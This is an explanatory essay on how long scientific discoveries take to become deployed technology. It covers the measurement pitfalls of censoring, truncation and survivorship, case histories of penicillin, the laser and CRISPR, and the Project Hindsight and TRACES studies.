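# How Long Scientific Discoveries Take to Become Deployed Technology

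## What counts as a lag between a discovery and its use

The lag between a discovery and its use is the number of years from a scientific finding to a technology that depends on it. Historians, economists and health researchers have measured such lags for decades, and their figures run from under four years to more than a century. Much of that spread arises because they measured between different events. The *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, from the UN's intellectual property agency (WIPO), gives an average of 10 years from a scientific article to the first patent that cites it, about 16.5 years from discovery to regulatory approval for genetically modified crops, and more than half a century for solar power to reach a significant share of its market. These figures are compatible because they measure different intervals.

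The question has become pressing because some people, including Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, expect AI to produce something like a century of scientific progress in about a decade. Whether patients or farmers would notice within that decade depends on how long findings take to reach them, and on whether AI shortens that wait too. Brooks, a roboticist, warns in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that people often confuse different time scales. Brooks estimates ten to twenty years for a research idea to become a solid laboratory demonstration, twenty years or more for software to spread at scale, and over fifty years of large-scale deployment for a technology to reshape an economy. These are rules of thumb drawn from remembered cases, so they need checking against measured lags.

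### Four stages and the events that mark them

A *discovery* is the first public report of a scientific finding that a later technology depends on. An *invention* is the first working version of the technology, such as a prototype or a patented design. *First use* is the first sale, approval or operational use outside the laboratory. *Deployment* is use by a stated share of the technology's potential users, and a deployment date is hard to interpret without that share. A *lag* is the time between any two of these events.

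Solar cells pass through all four stages, and Vaclav Smil's 2018 IEEE Spectrum article, *Photovoltaics in Satellites*, dates most of them. In 1839, Edmond Becquerel described the photovoltaic effect, the production of electricity by light, in a solution. William Adams and Richard Day found it in a solid, selenium, in 1876. Bell Telephone Laboratories made the silicon cell in 1954, which was the first able to run everyday electrical equipment, according to a US Department of Energy timeline. Apart from a few toys, practical use began in March 1958, when six cells together delivering one watt powered a transmitter on the Vanguard 1 satellite. Cost mattered little for satellites, but solar farms could spread only after the price of a cell fell from about $300 per watt in the mid-1950s to about $1 in 2011. Solar power supplied 1.1% of the world's electricity in 2015 and 8.7% in 2025, according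 to *Global Electricity Review 2026* by the energy research group Ember.

| Clock starts at | Silicon cell, 1954 | Satellite use, 1958 | 1.1% of world electricity, 2015 | 8.7% of world electricity, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect in a solution, 1839 | 115 years | 119 years | 176 years | 186 years |
| Effect in a solid, 1876 | 78 years | 82 years | 139 years | 149 years |
| Silicon cell, 1954 | – | 4 years | 61 years | 71 years |

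The lag for solar cells was therefore 4 years, 186 years, or almost any length in between, depending on the definitions used. It also depends on the place. If deployment means supplying a tenth of all electricity, solar cells had not reached that level worldwide by 2025, but they supplied 27% in Hungary.

Conclusions about lags have often depended entirely on the choice of start date. In *From Scientific Research to Social Utilization*, a paper submitted in 1977, Balazs challenged a list then cited as proof that science was turning into technology ever faster. The list gave 102 years for photography, 56 for the telephone, 14 for television and 5 each for the transistor and the laser. But the transistor's five years ran from 1948 to 1953, and John Bardeen and Walter Brattain already had a working transistor by 1948, so the list was counting from the invention. Balazs moved the start back to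 Michael Faraday's first observation of semiconductor behaviour, which the paper dates to 1839, and got roughly 115 years. The laser's lag rose from 5 years to 103, while the telephone's stayed at 56. Across seven technologies, the average rose from 19 years to about 75, and the lags no longer showed an acceleration.

Balazs's starting points are open to dispute too. Faraday's work is only distantly related to the transistor, and a historian who started with A. H. Wilson's 1931 theory of how semiconductors conduct would count 17 years to the first device. Either start is defensible, but anyone who claims that lags have shortened has to use the same rule for choosing the start in old and new cases.

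The choice of end date also changes the length of the lag. In *How long does biomedical research take?*, Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015) followed seven health measures in Britain. After the first evidence linking smoking with ill health, it took 26 years to ban television advertising and 54 to ban advertising widely. They concede that any starting point is partly arbitrary. For most of their comparisons, they count from when researchers had defined a clear intervention and selected it for testing, which can be years after the finding that inspired it.

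### What a distribution adds to an average

Even with both events fixed, the lag varies widely from one discovery to another. A *lag distribution* describes how lags vary across many discoveries. The ten lags below are made-up examples, measured from discovery to first use.

| Discovery | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag in years | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 13 | 18 | 30 | 55 | 110 |

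The *mean*, the sum divided by ten, is 25 years. The *median*, the midpoint between the fifth and sixth values, is 11. The *mode*, the most frequent value, is 3. A writer could honestly call any of these the typical lag. Seven of the ten discoveries have lags shorter than the mean, because the long lags of H, I and J raise it. A few very large values like these are called a *long tail*. Removing J lowers the mean to under 16 years but lowers the median only to 9.

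Researchers differ in which measure they report. Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2006), in *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, mainly use the mode to measure how quickly citations carry science through the American economy. Comparing their result with another study's mean would be like comparing 3 with 25 in the table above. Health researchers have mostly preferred a single average. Slote Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on lags in medical research and found that few were comparable and few reported ranges. In one that did, the middle half of cases spanned 221 years. Three studies reached the 17-year average in the title, but they measured different parts of the path from discovery to use.

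A count by the writer Brian Potter, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, shows the long tail. Potter had the AI model Claude estimate the earliest date at which somebody could have made each of 166 major inventions. This measures the gap from technical possibility to invention, which is related to the lag from discovery to invention but not the same. The gap was 50 years or less for 64% of the inventions when counted from the date the invention first became plausible, and for 90% when counted from the date it would have been straightforward. Eight inventions had gaps of more than a thousand years. Potter calls the dates an AI's best guess, and the individual gaps deserve no more trust than that, but the overall pattern of many short gaps and a few enormous ones would probably hold even if the dates were off by a good deal.

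### Forward lags, backward lags and censoring

A researcher can collect lags from either end.

- **Forward lag:** take every discovery that a field reported in 1980 and follow each one onward. Record the year in which it reached first use, if it ever did.
- **Backward lag:** take every product that an industry first sold in 2020 and trace each one back. Record the year of the discovery it drew on.
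- **Censoring:** suppose a discovery of 2015 will reach first use in 2045. A survey in 2026 has no lag to record for it, so the long lag drops out of the data.

Censoring lowers average lags. If an observer watched each discovery in the invented table for only 20 years, H, I and J would be missing, and the mean of the other seven would be just under 8 years instead of 25. Science|Business' *Basic research takes an average of 3.7 years to be cited* (2023) reports that the European Research Council examined 6,671 projects it funded between 2007 and 2016 and found an average of 3.7 years from a paper to a patent application citing it. By then, patent applications had cited work from 40% of the projects. The other 60% had no lag to include in the average, and a project funded in 2016 had had at most about seven years to be cited.

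Epidemiologists have worked out this problem more fully than researchers who study technology, because they must estimate the delay from infection to symptoms while an epidemic is still under way. They distinguish right censoring from right truncation. In right censoring, the observer knows that a case has started but has not seen it end. Right-truncated data include only cases that have already reached the end event, which tilts the sample toward short times (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021, *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*). *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate for early Covid-19 in which the average incubation period rose from 3.49 to 4.69 days after correction, and simulations in which the uncorrected mean was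 too low by as much as half.

They also describe a second distortion, which affects backward lags whenever the number of starting events is growing. *Forward-looking serial intervals correctly link epidemic growth to reproduction numbers* gives the formula. In a simplified form, with discoveries in place of infections, it reads

b(τ) ∝ P(s − τ) × f(τ)

Here *s* is the year the researcher collects the new technologies, and b(τ) is the share of them with a backward lag of τ years. P(s − τ) is the number of discoveries made τ years earlier, and f(τ) is the share of discoveries with a forward lag of τ years. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".

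Suppose half of all discoveries take 10 years to reach use and half take 40. The mean lag measured forward from discoveries is then 25 years. If the number of discoveries per year is constant, the mean measured backward from products is also 25 years. If the number instead doubles every decade, this year's products come from the discoveries of 10 years ago, which were half as numerous as today's, and those of 40 years ago, which were a sixteenth as numerous. Products with a 10-year lag therefore outnumber those with a 40-year lag by eight to one, and the mean backward lag is only about 13 years, even though discoveries take just as long to reach use.

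The example distinguishes the *discovery rate*, which is the number of discoveries of a given quality per year, from *compression*, which is a shortening of the lag itself. A rising discovery rate can make backward lags look compressed even if no forward lag has changed.

### Discoveries that never reach use

Some of the European Research Council's uncited projects are slow and others will never lead to a patent, but nobody can yet tell which. Studies that begin from finished technologies avoid this problem because their samples contain only successes, a limitation known as *survivorship*. Slote Morris and colleagues list several well-known studies of medical and industrial research that work backward from practice, and Potter's list of major inventions has the same limitation.

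Backward studies probably leave out many discoveries, because they count only those that reached use. *Problems of Definition and Measurement*, a chapter published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, says that "most scientific discoveries are immediately useless", although any of them might eventually find a use. If 20 of 100 discoveries reach use, after 15 years on average, a backward study finds those 20 and reports a lag of 15 years. That figure is accurate for the 20, but someone with a new discovery would also want to know that it has a one in five chance of reaching use. The full 100 have no median lag, because fewer than half ever reach use. A forward study can avoid this problem by reporting the share of discoveries in use after 10, 20 and 30 years.

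### The limits of the straight line

The four stages resemble what historians call the linear model of innovation, in which scientific research precedes technological innovation. Narayanamurti, Odumosu and Vinsel (2013), who describe the model this way, reject the split between basic and applied research that goes with it, and much historical evidence supports them. Edgerton (2008), in *The Shock of the Old*, points out that people flew before aeronautical engineering existed and took photographs long before anyone had a theory of the photographic process. According to Balazs's history of the transistor, several inventors built crystal detectors for radio between 1904 and 1907, about 25 years before Wilson explained how such materials conduct, so the detector's lag is negative if measured from his explanation.

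Technology also prompts new scientific research. OpenMind's *Radical Innovations*, an economist's essay, says that few physicists studied solids before the transistor appeared in 1947, and that solid-state physics became the largest branch of physics within years. Radio astronomy began when Karl Jansky, a telephone engineer, was looking for the source of static on overseas calls.

A single product draws on many findings. The transistor needed quantum mechanics, Wilson's theory and later work on the surfaces of semiconductors, along with wartime experience in making germanium and silicon rectifiers for radar. These have different dates, so the transistor's lag depends on which one a historian treats as decisive. Sometimes a product is held up by engineering rather than science. In Potter's account, the jet engine had to wait for better compressors and heat-resistant steels, and the aeroplane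 for a light enough engine. In such cases, a long gap after the relevant discovery is little evidence of how slowly people took up the science.

Slote Morris and colleagues accept that the path from research to practice is messy and full of loops, but they defend a linear model for measuring lags because it marks steps that most cases share. This is reasonable as long as researchers report the dates along with the finding they are counting from. The model then measures the time between steps without implying anything about what caused them.

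## Penicillin, the laser and CRISPR, dated stage by stage

Dated stages measure how long each step took without explaining why it took that long. The explanation depends on what people were doing in the meantime. For penicillin, the laser and the gene-editing tool CRISPR, historians and scientists have recorded this in some detail. Most of the delays in the three histories had one of four causes:

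- **Missing knowledge:** somebody still had to find something out, including how to make the technology work at all.
- **Missing attention:** people knew enough to make progress, but hardly anyone was trying.
- **Missing production:** the technology worked, but nobody could make enough of it, or make it cheaply and reliably.
- **Required testing:** developers had to show that it was safe and effective before people could use it.

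### Penicillin

| Date | Stage | Years since Fleming's paper |
|---|---|---|
| September 1928 | Alexander Fleming notices a mould killing bacteria | – |
| June 1929 | Fleming publishes the finding | 0 |
| 1939 | An Oxford team begins serious work on purification | 10 |
| February 1941 | The Oxford team treats its first patient | 12 |
| March 1944 | Pfizer opens the first large plant to grow the mould in deep tanks | 15 |
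| March 1945 | American pharmacies sell penicillin to the public | 16 |
| June 1946 | British pharmacies sell it on prescription | 17 |

Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, mentioned medical treatment only in passing in his 1929 paper. According to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*, his assistants Stuart Craddock and Frederick Ridley tried to isolate the active substance, but it was so unstable that they produced only crude solutions. The biochemist Harold Raistrick also tried and failed. Bacteriologists found a minor use for the crude material, killing some of the bacteria in a mixed culture so that the survivors were easier to isolate.

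Raistrick's group published its attempt to purify penicillin in 1932, and the Oxford team under Howard Florey and Ernst Chain started in earnest in 1939, so the work was neglected for about seven years. It is hard to tell how much this delayed penicillin. At Oxford, Edward Abraham removed impurities by alumina column chromatography, then a new technique, so an equally determined team in 1932 might have been unable to do the same. But Norman Heatley's earlier step, which moved the penicillin from the mould's broth into a solvent and then back into water, used fairly ordinary chemistry, and somebody could probably have tried it sooner.

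In 1940 Florey showed that penicillin protected mice from a deadly infection. By 1941 the main problem was production. The Oxford team needed up to 500 litres of mould filtrate a week and grew the mould in baths, bedpans, milk churns and food tins. In February 1941 the team gave penicillin to Albert Alexander, a policeman with a severe infection from a scratch. He improved remarkably within days, but the supply ran out and he died.

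The war had left British chemical companies with no capacity to spare, so Florey and Heatley went to the United States. They reached a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, on 14 July 1941, according to the medical history journal Hektoen International (2024). The laboratory already had much of what they needed. Its staff had been growing moulds throughout a liquid, rather than just on the surface, since the mid-1930s, according to The Biomedical Scientist. They also tried corn-steep liquor, a by-product of corn milling, in nearly all their fermentation work. When Andrew Moyer added it to the penicillin broth, the yield rose tenfold.

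Florey's mould produced only traces of penicillin when submerged, so the laboratory searched for a better strain and found its best one on a mouldy cantaloupe from a Peoria market. The Spokesman-Review, an American newspaper, reports that this strain yielded 200 times as much penicillin as Fleming's mould. Researchers elsewhere then used X-rays and ultraviolet light to produce mutants that yielded still more.

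In late 1941 the US wartime research office twice brought drug companies together to share results. George Merck, whose company had already done some penicillin research, doubted that anyone could make enough with existing methods, but changed his mind at the December meeting after hearing about the corn-steep liquor. In 1943 the War Production Board examined more than 175 companies, selected 21 and gave them priority for construction materials. Some companies worried that fermentation plants would become worthless if chemists learned to synthesise penicillin, but wartime demand probably made that risk easier to accept.

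American penicillin output rose more than 300-fold, from 21 billion units in 1943 to more than 6.8 trillion in 1945. The price of 100,000 units fell from $20 in 1943 to less than ten cents in 1949.

Both the money and the fermentation methods were necessary, but the methods came first. Merck committed his company because the yield had improved, and without that improvement the government would have had to pay for a vast number of shallow pans. War funding then got many companies to build plants at the same time, when they might otherwise have waited to see how the first one did. In Britain the war also caused delay by hampering the Oxford research and tying up the factories, and British patients could not buy penicillin until more than a year after Americans could.

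Testing added little time because doctors did it while production was growing. Chester Keefer, who rationed the civilian supply in the United States, collected clinical information on the patients who received it. By 1944 penicillin was the main treatment for syphilis in the British and American armed forces, so its first use came at least a year before general sale, which took 16 years. Those 16 years comprised roughly five of laboratory work (1929 to 1932 and 1939 to 1941), seven of neglect and four of learning to make the drug in quantity.

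### The laser

| Date | Stage | Years since Einstein's work | Years since the first laser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | Albert Einstein describes stimulated emission | 0 | – |
| 1951 | Charles Townes thinks of the maser | 34 | – |
| 1954 | Townes's group operates a maser | 37 | – |
| 1960 | Theodore Maiman operates a laser | 43 | 0 |
| Early 1970s | Laser-guided bombs are ready for field use | About 55 | About 12 |
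| 1974 | A supermarket scans barcodes at the checkout | 57 | 14 |
| 1977 | Telephone companies carry calls through optical fibre | 60 | 17 |
| 1982 | Compact disc players go on sale | 65 | 22 |

An atom or molecule that has absorbed energy can release it as light. Einstein showed that light of the right wavelength can trigger this release, which strengthens the original wave without changing its wavelength. This process, called *stimulated emission*, is hard to exploit because most atoms in an ordinary material are in their lowest energy state and absorb more light than the few excited ones emit. A device that amplifies light or microwaves therefore needs a *population inversion*, in which most of the material's atoms or molecules are excited.

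Townes, a physicist at Columbia University, wanted a source of microwaves with shorter wavelengths than existing sources could produce, which the US military hoped to use for compact radar. The historian Joan Bromberg, in *Amazing Light* in Invention & Technology, describes how he solved the problem in April 1951 while sitting on a park bench in Washington. He knew that Edward Purcell and Robert Pound at Harvard had produced a population inversion in a crystal the year before, but he calculated that a single pass through excited molecules would amplify microwaves only slightly. His work on radar had taught him about feedback, which returns part of an amplifier's output to the amplifier. A metal cavity of the right size would reflect the microwaves back through the molecules repeatedly, amplifying them further with each pass.

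Building the device took three years. Townes's student James Gordon and his colleague Herbert Zeiger sent a beam of ammonia through an electric field that pushed the unexcited molecules aside and let the excited ones continue into the cavity. By April 1954 the device was continuously producing about a hundred-millionth of a watt. Townes's group named it the *maser*, for microwave amplification by stimulated emission of radiation.

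By then 37 years had passed since Einstein's work. The early part of the wait was largely due to missing knowledge. *Being Coherent*, a historical note that dates Einstein's proof to 1916, describes the quantum physics of that time as too primitive for any practical use of the effect. But according to the American Institute of Physics' *Bright Idea*, scientists had the theory and the optical techniques to build a laser in the 1930s, though nothing brought the two together.

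Bromberg's explanation is that the necessary ideas belonged to different professions. Physicists knew about stimulated emission and electrical engineers knew about feedback, but few people knew both until wartime radar research forced physicists to learn engineering. Two near misses support this. Purcell and Pound achieved an inversion, but they were interested in pure physics and did not plan to use it in a device. Joseph Weber, a former Navy engineer, learned about stimulated emission in a quantum mechanics class and immediately realised that it could amplify microwaves. But he did not think of adding a cavity, and he gave up when he calculated how weak the effect would be.

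The claim about the 1930s is probably too strong for the maser, though perhaps not for the laser. Nobody had demonstrated a population inversion before 1950, and Townes's group chose its wavelength partly because it could buy ready-made detectors and waveguides for that wavelength. The government had sold surplus radar parts very cheaply after the war. So the war supplied equipment as well as people with both kinds of training, and it is hard to say whether the equipment or the people mattered more.

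The step from maser to laser took six more years, partly because physicists expected to master shorter wavelengths one band at a time, as they always had. In September 1957 Townes worked out that the required inversion hardly depended on the wavelength, so they could skip directly to visible light. He and Arthur Schawlow published a design in December 1958, and several groups began competing to build it. Schawlow had rejected pink ruby because of another researcher's measurements. Maiman, at Hughes Research Laboratories, distrusted the measurements, put a ruby inside the coil of a photographer's flash lamp, and had a laser by mid-1960.

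Military money sped up laser research as a whole but did not determine who built the first laser. TRG, the inventor Gordon Gould's company, asked the Pentagon's research agency for $300,000 and received $999,000. The agency then classified the project. Gould could not get a security clearance because he had once belonged to a Marxist study group, so he could not work fully on the project.

Lasers attracted plenty of attention after 1960. By 1962 about 400 companies were doing laser research, and Pentagon spending on outside laser research grew from about $1.5 million in 1960 to about $20 million in fiscal year 1963. Even so, Bromberg writes that getting lasers to market took the rest of the decade, because engineers had to make them reliable and affordable. Civilian uses also depended on other inventions. Optical fibre, for example, needed glass clear enough to carry light for kilometres,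 which did not exist until 1970. Delay in using Einstein's idea therefore explains only part of the 65 years between that idea and the compact disc.

### CRISPR

| Year | Finding | Years until the first approved therapy, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Yoshizumi Ishino's team reports odd repeats in the DNA of a bacterium | 36 |
| 2002 | Researchers name the repeats CRISPR and find genes next to them | 21 |
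| 2005 | Francisco Mojica and others match the DNA between the repeats to viruses | 18 |
| 2007 | An experiment shows that CRISPR gives bacteria immunity | 16 |
| 2012 | Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna make it cut DNA at a chosen place | 11 |

Bacteria use CRISPR to recognize viruses that have attacked before. They store short pieces of viral DNA, called spacers, between repeated sequences in their own DNA. When the same virus attacks again, the bacterium copies the stored piece into RNA, which guides a cutting protein to the matching stretch of viral DNA. Charpentier and Doudna worked out that two small RNAs guide the cut and proposed joining them into one. *Harnessing bacterial immunity* describes this step as the first suggestion that people could use the system to edit genes. After that, anyone who wanted to cut a particular gene only had to design a matching guide RNA.

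Some of the slow progress in the first 20 years was due to neglect. *From Origin to the Present*, a review of the field, notes that the 1987 repeats attracted little research interest. Mojica, a doctoral student in Spain, saw similar repeats in an unrelated salt-loving microbe in the early 1990s. He learned of the Japanese paper only by searching the literature by hand, as was normal then, according to *The CRISPR-Cas System and Clinical Applications of CRISPR-Based Gene Editing in Hematology*.

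More attention might not have helped much, though. The clue to CRISPR's function was that its spacers match viral DNA, and researchers couldn't see the match until those viruses had been sequenced. *CRISPR/Cas-Mediated Genome Engineering in Plants* attributes the long delay in understanding CRISPR to this lack of sequence data. For much of the wait, CRISPR researchers depended on other people to sequence more genomes. Missing knowledge was also an obstacle, though a smaller one, after 2007. Liu, Amdaoud and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the Links Between Science and Technology With Citations and Semantics*, mention a 2008 CRISPR patent application that the US patent office rejected because nobody had yet fully worked out the mechanism. At least one group was trying to turn CRISPR into an invention four years early, but lacked the knowledge to do so.

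The first approved CRISPR therapy was Casgevy, a treatment for two inherited blood disorders that British regulators approved in November 2023 and American regulators in December. That was 36 years after the initial unexplained observation, 16 years after biologists understood what CRISPR was for, and 11 years after it became a working tool in 2012. The 16-year lag has the fairest starting point for measuring how long people take to use a finding. The 11-year lag runs from invention to first use as a medicine, though Liu and colleagues treat the 2012 work as both a discovery and an invention. None of the three is the lag to first use of any kind, because CRISPR was in use as a research tool well before 2023.

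Doctors treated the first patient in the Casgevy trials in 2019, seven years after the CRISPR gene-editing tool appeared. The trials and regulatory review then took nearly five years.

### Faster second uses

In May 2025 the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia and Penn Medicine announced that they had treated a baby, KJ, with a CRISPR therapy made only for him (Penn Medicine's *World's first patient treated with personalized CRISPR gene editing therapy* (2025)). KJ was born with a severe deficiency of CPS1, an enzyme that helps the liver remove ammonia. The review *In Vivo Base Editing for Neonatal Inborn Errors of Metabolism* estimates that about half of babies with the newborn form die in early infancy. His doctors used a base editor, a CRISPR tool that changes a single letter of DNA without cutting through both strands.

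The team designed and manufactured the treatment within six months of KJ's birth. He received the first dose about seven months after his genetic diagnosis. According to *Advances in CRISPR Base Editing*, those months included tests in cells with KJ's mutation, in mice and in monkeys or similar primates, as well as getting permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to treat him. After treatment, KJ could eat more protein and needed half as much ammonia-lowering medicine. He also got through viral infections without the dangerous ammonia surges that doctors had feared. He had no serious side effects, but his doctors do not yet know how long the benefit will last.

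This was possible because most of the treatment already existed. The fatty particles that carry the therapy into the liver and the RNA that encodes the editor can stay the same for different patients. Only the guide RNA has to match the patient's mutation.

KJ's seven months ended with an experimental treatment, so a closer comparison than Casgevy's 11 years to approval is the four years from programmable cutting in 2012 to the first patient to receive CRISPR-edited cells, in a Chinese cancer trial in 2016. By that measure, KJ's treatment was about seven times as fast. But it was for one baby with a disease so dangerous that the FDA had good reason to accept more uncertainty. The seven months also exclude the years other scientists had spent developing base editors.

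In February 2026 the FDA published draft guidance that would let companies repeat the process. Its "plausible mechanism framework" is for treatments so individual that an ordinary randomised trial may be impossible. The law firm McDermott stresses in *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies* that the guidance creates no new approval pathway and that the legal standards for safety and effectiveness still apply.

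A second draft, published on 27 October 2026, goes further. *FDA Proposes a Path for Personalized Gene Editing*, from the Michigan industry association MichBio, explains how it would work. A company would apply for one licence covering a gene-editing treatment for one disease, and would define in advance which parts may vary, such as the guide RNA. If a new patient had a different mutation within those limits, the company could add a version for it as a manufacturing change. It could do this without a new trial if existing clinical evidence and laboratory tests were good enough. It would still have to check every new combination of guide and editor for unintended edits. It would need the FDA's approval before widening the limits, and a fundamental change to the treatment could require a new application.

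If the FDA adopts this, later versions of an approved treatment could skip much of the testing that delayed Casgevy. The guidance is still a non-binding draft, and comments closed on 27 November 2026 (FDA's *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026)). It shows what the FDA intends but is not yet evidence that approvals have become faster.

The older cases also include fast second uses. Pfizer could grow penicillin in deep tanks because it had developed similar fermentation methods about twenty years earlier to make citric acid. After Maiman showed that a flash lamp could power a laser, Peter Sorokin and Mirek Stevenson at IBM adopted the lamp and within a few months, by November 1960, had made a laser from a different crystal. COVID-19 vaccines are a more recent example. In each case the developers could reuse the part that had taken longest the first time. There is much less reason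 to expect a second use to be quick when it needs a new version of that part.

### The causes of delay compared

| Cause | Penicillin, 1929 to 1945 | Laser, 1917 to the 1980s | CRISPR, 1987 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | About 5 years of purification work | Until about 1930, and 9 years of design and building after 1951 | Most of the 25 years to 2012 |
| Missing attention | About 7 years | Up to 20 years before 1951 | Some of the years to 2002 |
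| Missing production | About 4 years | A decade or more after 1960 | Not a main cause |
| Required testing | Ran alongside production | Little | Nearly 5 years of trials and review, plus earlier laboratory tests |

These allocations are rough because the causes overlap. Few people studied the CRISPR repeats partly because there was so little data, and penicillin probably attracted few chemists in the 1930s because others had failed to purify it. Missing knowledge still accounts for most of the wait for CRISPR but only about a third of the wait for penicillin, where neglect accounts for a larger share. Missing knowledge and neglect may each have delayed the laser by roughly twenty years. A remedy for one cause would have helped some cases much more than others. For instance, better literature searching might have brought Mojica to Ishino's paper sooner, but it would not have supplied the additional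 penicillin Albert Alexander needed.

Speeding up science can speed up technology by supplying missing knowledge. It is less clear whether more research helps when useful discoveries go unnoticed, because the same engineers and doctors would have more findings to keep up with. Building factories and running clinical trials would still take time, although the penicillin case shows that governments can get factories built faster when they want something badly enough.

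### The limits of three famous cases

All three discoveries led to Nobel Prizes, and people study their histories because they succeeded. Like Potter's list of inventions, this sample has survivorship bias, so it cannot show what share of discoveries reach use or how long a typical one takes.

Famous cases like these also give a distorted picture of scientific neglect. Biologists who could have studied the 1987 repeats more closely had many other puzzling observations to choose from, and most of those presumably led nowhere. Suppose that one of 500 puzzles leads to something as useful as CRISPR, and that each takes a researcher a year to investigate. Finding the useful one would then take about 250 researcher-years on average, so ignoring any particular puzzle would be reasonable. To judge whether scientists neglect too much, we would also need to know what happened to the puzzles that didn't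 lead to something like CRISPR.

The laser's history includes a few less successful projects. Robert Dicke at Princeton patented an infrared maser but never tried to build it. Even the maser found only a small market, in work such as radio astronomy that needed extreme sensitivity, because engineers soon developed other amplifiers that were tougher and easier to use. These projects are on record mainly because the laser succeeded, which gave historians much more reason to look for them.

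## Samples of innovations traced by historians and reported by firms

To find out how long innovations usually take, researchers have assembled samples of five to well over a hundred cases and dated the origins of each. Most relied on experts or company executives for the dates, and one study used an AI model. Every sample includes only technologies that somebody built, so all are subject to survivorship bias. The results differ considerably, largely because the researchers looked back over different periods and chose different events as end points.

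### Project Hindsight

In the 1960s the US Defense Department was spending heavily on research and wanted evidence of what it gained from it. The final report of the resulting study, *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), covers 20 weapon systems and other pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a howitzer, a cargo aircraft and a navigation satellite.

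Teams of scientists and engineers spent about three months on each system. A team first compared the system with the one it replaced and listed the science and technology that the older one had not used. It then asked the engineers behind each new component where the idea had come from, went to the person or document they named, and repeated this until it reached the originator. The teams recorded each step as an *event*, meaning a new idea and the work that first tested it. They documented 710 events, which the project's staff thought was between a third and a half of what a more exhaustive search would have found.

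The teams classed 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Only about two of the 710 events came from *undirected* research, which scientists do to extend knowledge rather than to solve an assigned problem. Basic research on an assigned problem entered the development of a weapon about nine years after scientists conceived it. Some undirected research took 20 years or more.

Many of the lags were short because engineers had asked for the research. In over 85% of the technological events, a group working on an application had already defined the problem. Some of the research came after the decision to build the weapon. The army began developing the Lance missile after being assured that the necessary knowledge already existed, yet 41% of Lance's events occurred after development had started, as did 60% of Minuteman II's. Researchers also started work quickly, with a median time of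 a few days between having an idea and beginning work on it in a sample of events. The mean was three to four weeks, because a few delays were much longer.

The project tested the reliability of tracing ideas through interviews by having two teams study the Mark 46 torpedo separately. One team investigated almost 40% more events than the other. The larger set included about 90% of the events in the smaller one, and the two teams' results were similar on who had paid for the work and who had done it. This suggests that different teams applied the rules consistently, but it provides little evidence about whether the rules gave older science a fair chance of being counted.

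The teams concentrated on contributions made after the Second World War. Developers started work on Bullpup, an air-to-ground missile, in 1954, so a post-war idea that was ready by then could be at most nine years old. Comparing the weapon with an older one also excluded any science that both generations used. Engineers constantly relied on Newton's laws, Ohm's law and Maxwell's equations, usually from handbooks, but the teams did not count these as new.

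The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering warns that the study's period, 1946 to 1963, allows no valid conclusion about the long-term value of undirected research. It also doubts that anyone unfamiliar with wave mechanics or the theory of electrons in solids could have invented the transistor. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who led the project, wrote in 1967 that their results did not cast doubt on the value of undirected science over 50 years or more.

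*Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study*, a news report from the time, describes continuing criticism from scientists despite these qualifications. Federal research officials doubted that Hindsight had much bearing on the usefulness of basic research in general, but they were considering using its methods to study basic research directly.

### TRACES and the look-back window

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, responded by commissioning a study called TRACES from the Illinois Institute of Technology. Its researchers chose five civilian innovations:

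- the contraceptive pill
- the video tape recorder
- the electron microscope
- magnetic ferrites, which are compounds used in early computer memory
- matrix isolation, a technique for trapping unstable molecules in a frozen gas so that chemists can study them

They traced each innovation from its introduction back as far as they could, in some cases to the 1850s. About 70% of the events they found were *nonmission* research, which scientists did to understand something, without special regard for its use. This research was most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

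The history of ferrites begins with crystal chemistry in 1895 and continues, with gaps of many years, through work on telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism. Research peaked in the 1930s, and ferrites were first used commercially in computers in the early 1950s. An investigator who looked back 20 years from that first use would have found much of the work on ferrites themselves but none of the early crystal chemistry.

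The TRACES figures allow an estimate of how much a shorter look-back would have changed the result. Twenty years before an innovation, scientists had done 70% of the nonmission research but only 38% of the *mission-oriented* research, which aims at a particular application. A 20-year limit would therefore leave out a much larger share of the nonmission research. The table starts with 100 events, of which 70 are nonmission. For simplicity, the other 30 are all treated as following the timing of mission-oriented research.

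| How far back the researchers look | Nonmission events they find | Other events they find | Nonmission share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| 30 years | 49 | 23.4 | 68% |
| 20 years | 21 | 18.6 | 53% |
| 10 years | 10.5 | 11.4 | 48% |

Basic research dominates the histories when there is no limit on how far back they go, but accounts for about half of them with a 20-year limit. The true share would be a little lower, because the other 30 events include some late product development, which would still fall within a short window. A 20-year limit also prevents historians from recording any lag longer than 20 years.

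The window explains only part of the disagreement. It lowers the share of basic research in TRACES from 70% to about 50%, whereas Hindsight's teams classed only 9% of events as science of any kind. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of technologies. The TRACES cases were new kinds of product, while most of Hindsight's were improved versions of existing weapons, and a better torpedo needs less new science than the first electron microscope. TRACES also left more room for judgement in classifying events, so its researchers may have counted some work as nonmission research that Hindsight's teams would have called technology. Finally, TRACES left out engineering done after the innovation.

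The sponsors' interests may have mattered too, since each sponsor got a result that suited it. The Defense Department wanted to know whether its research money was producing better weapons. The NSF needed to justify funding science with no immediate use, and its staff worked closely with the TRACES researchers.

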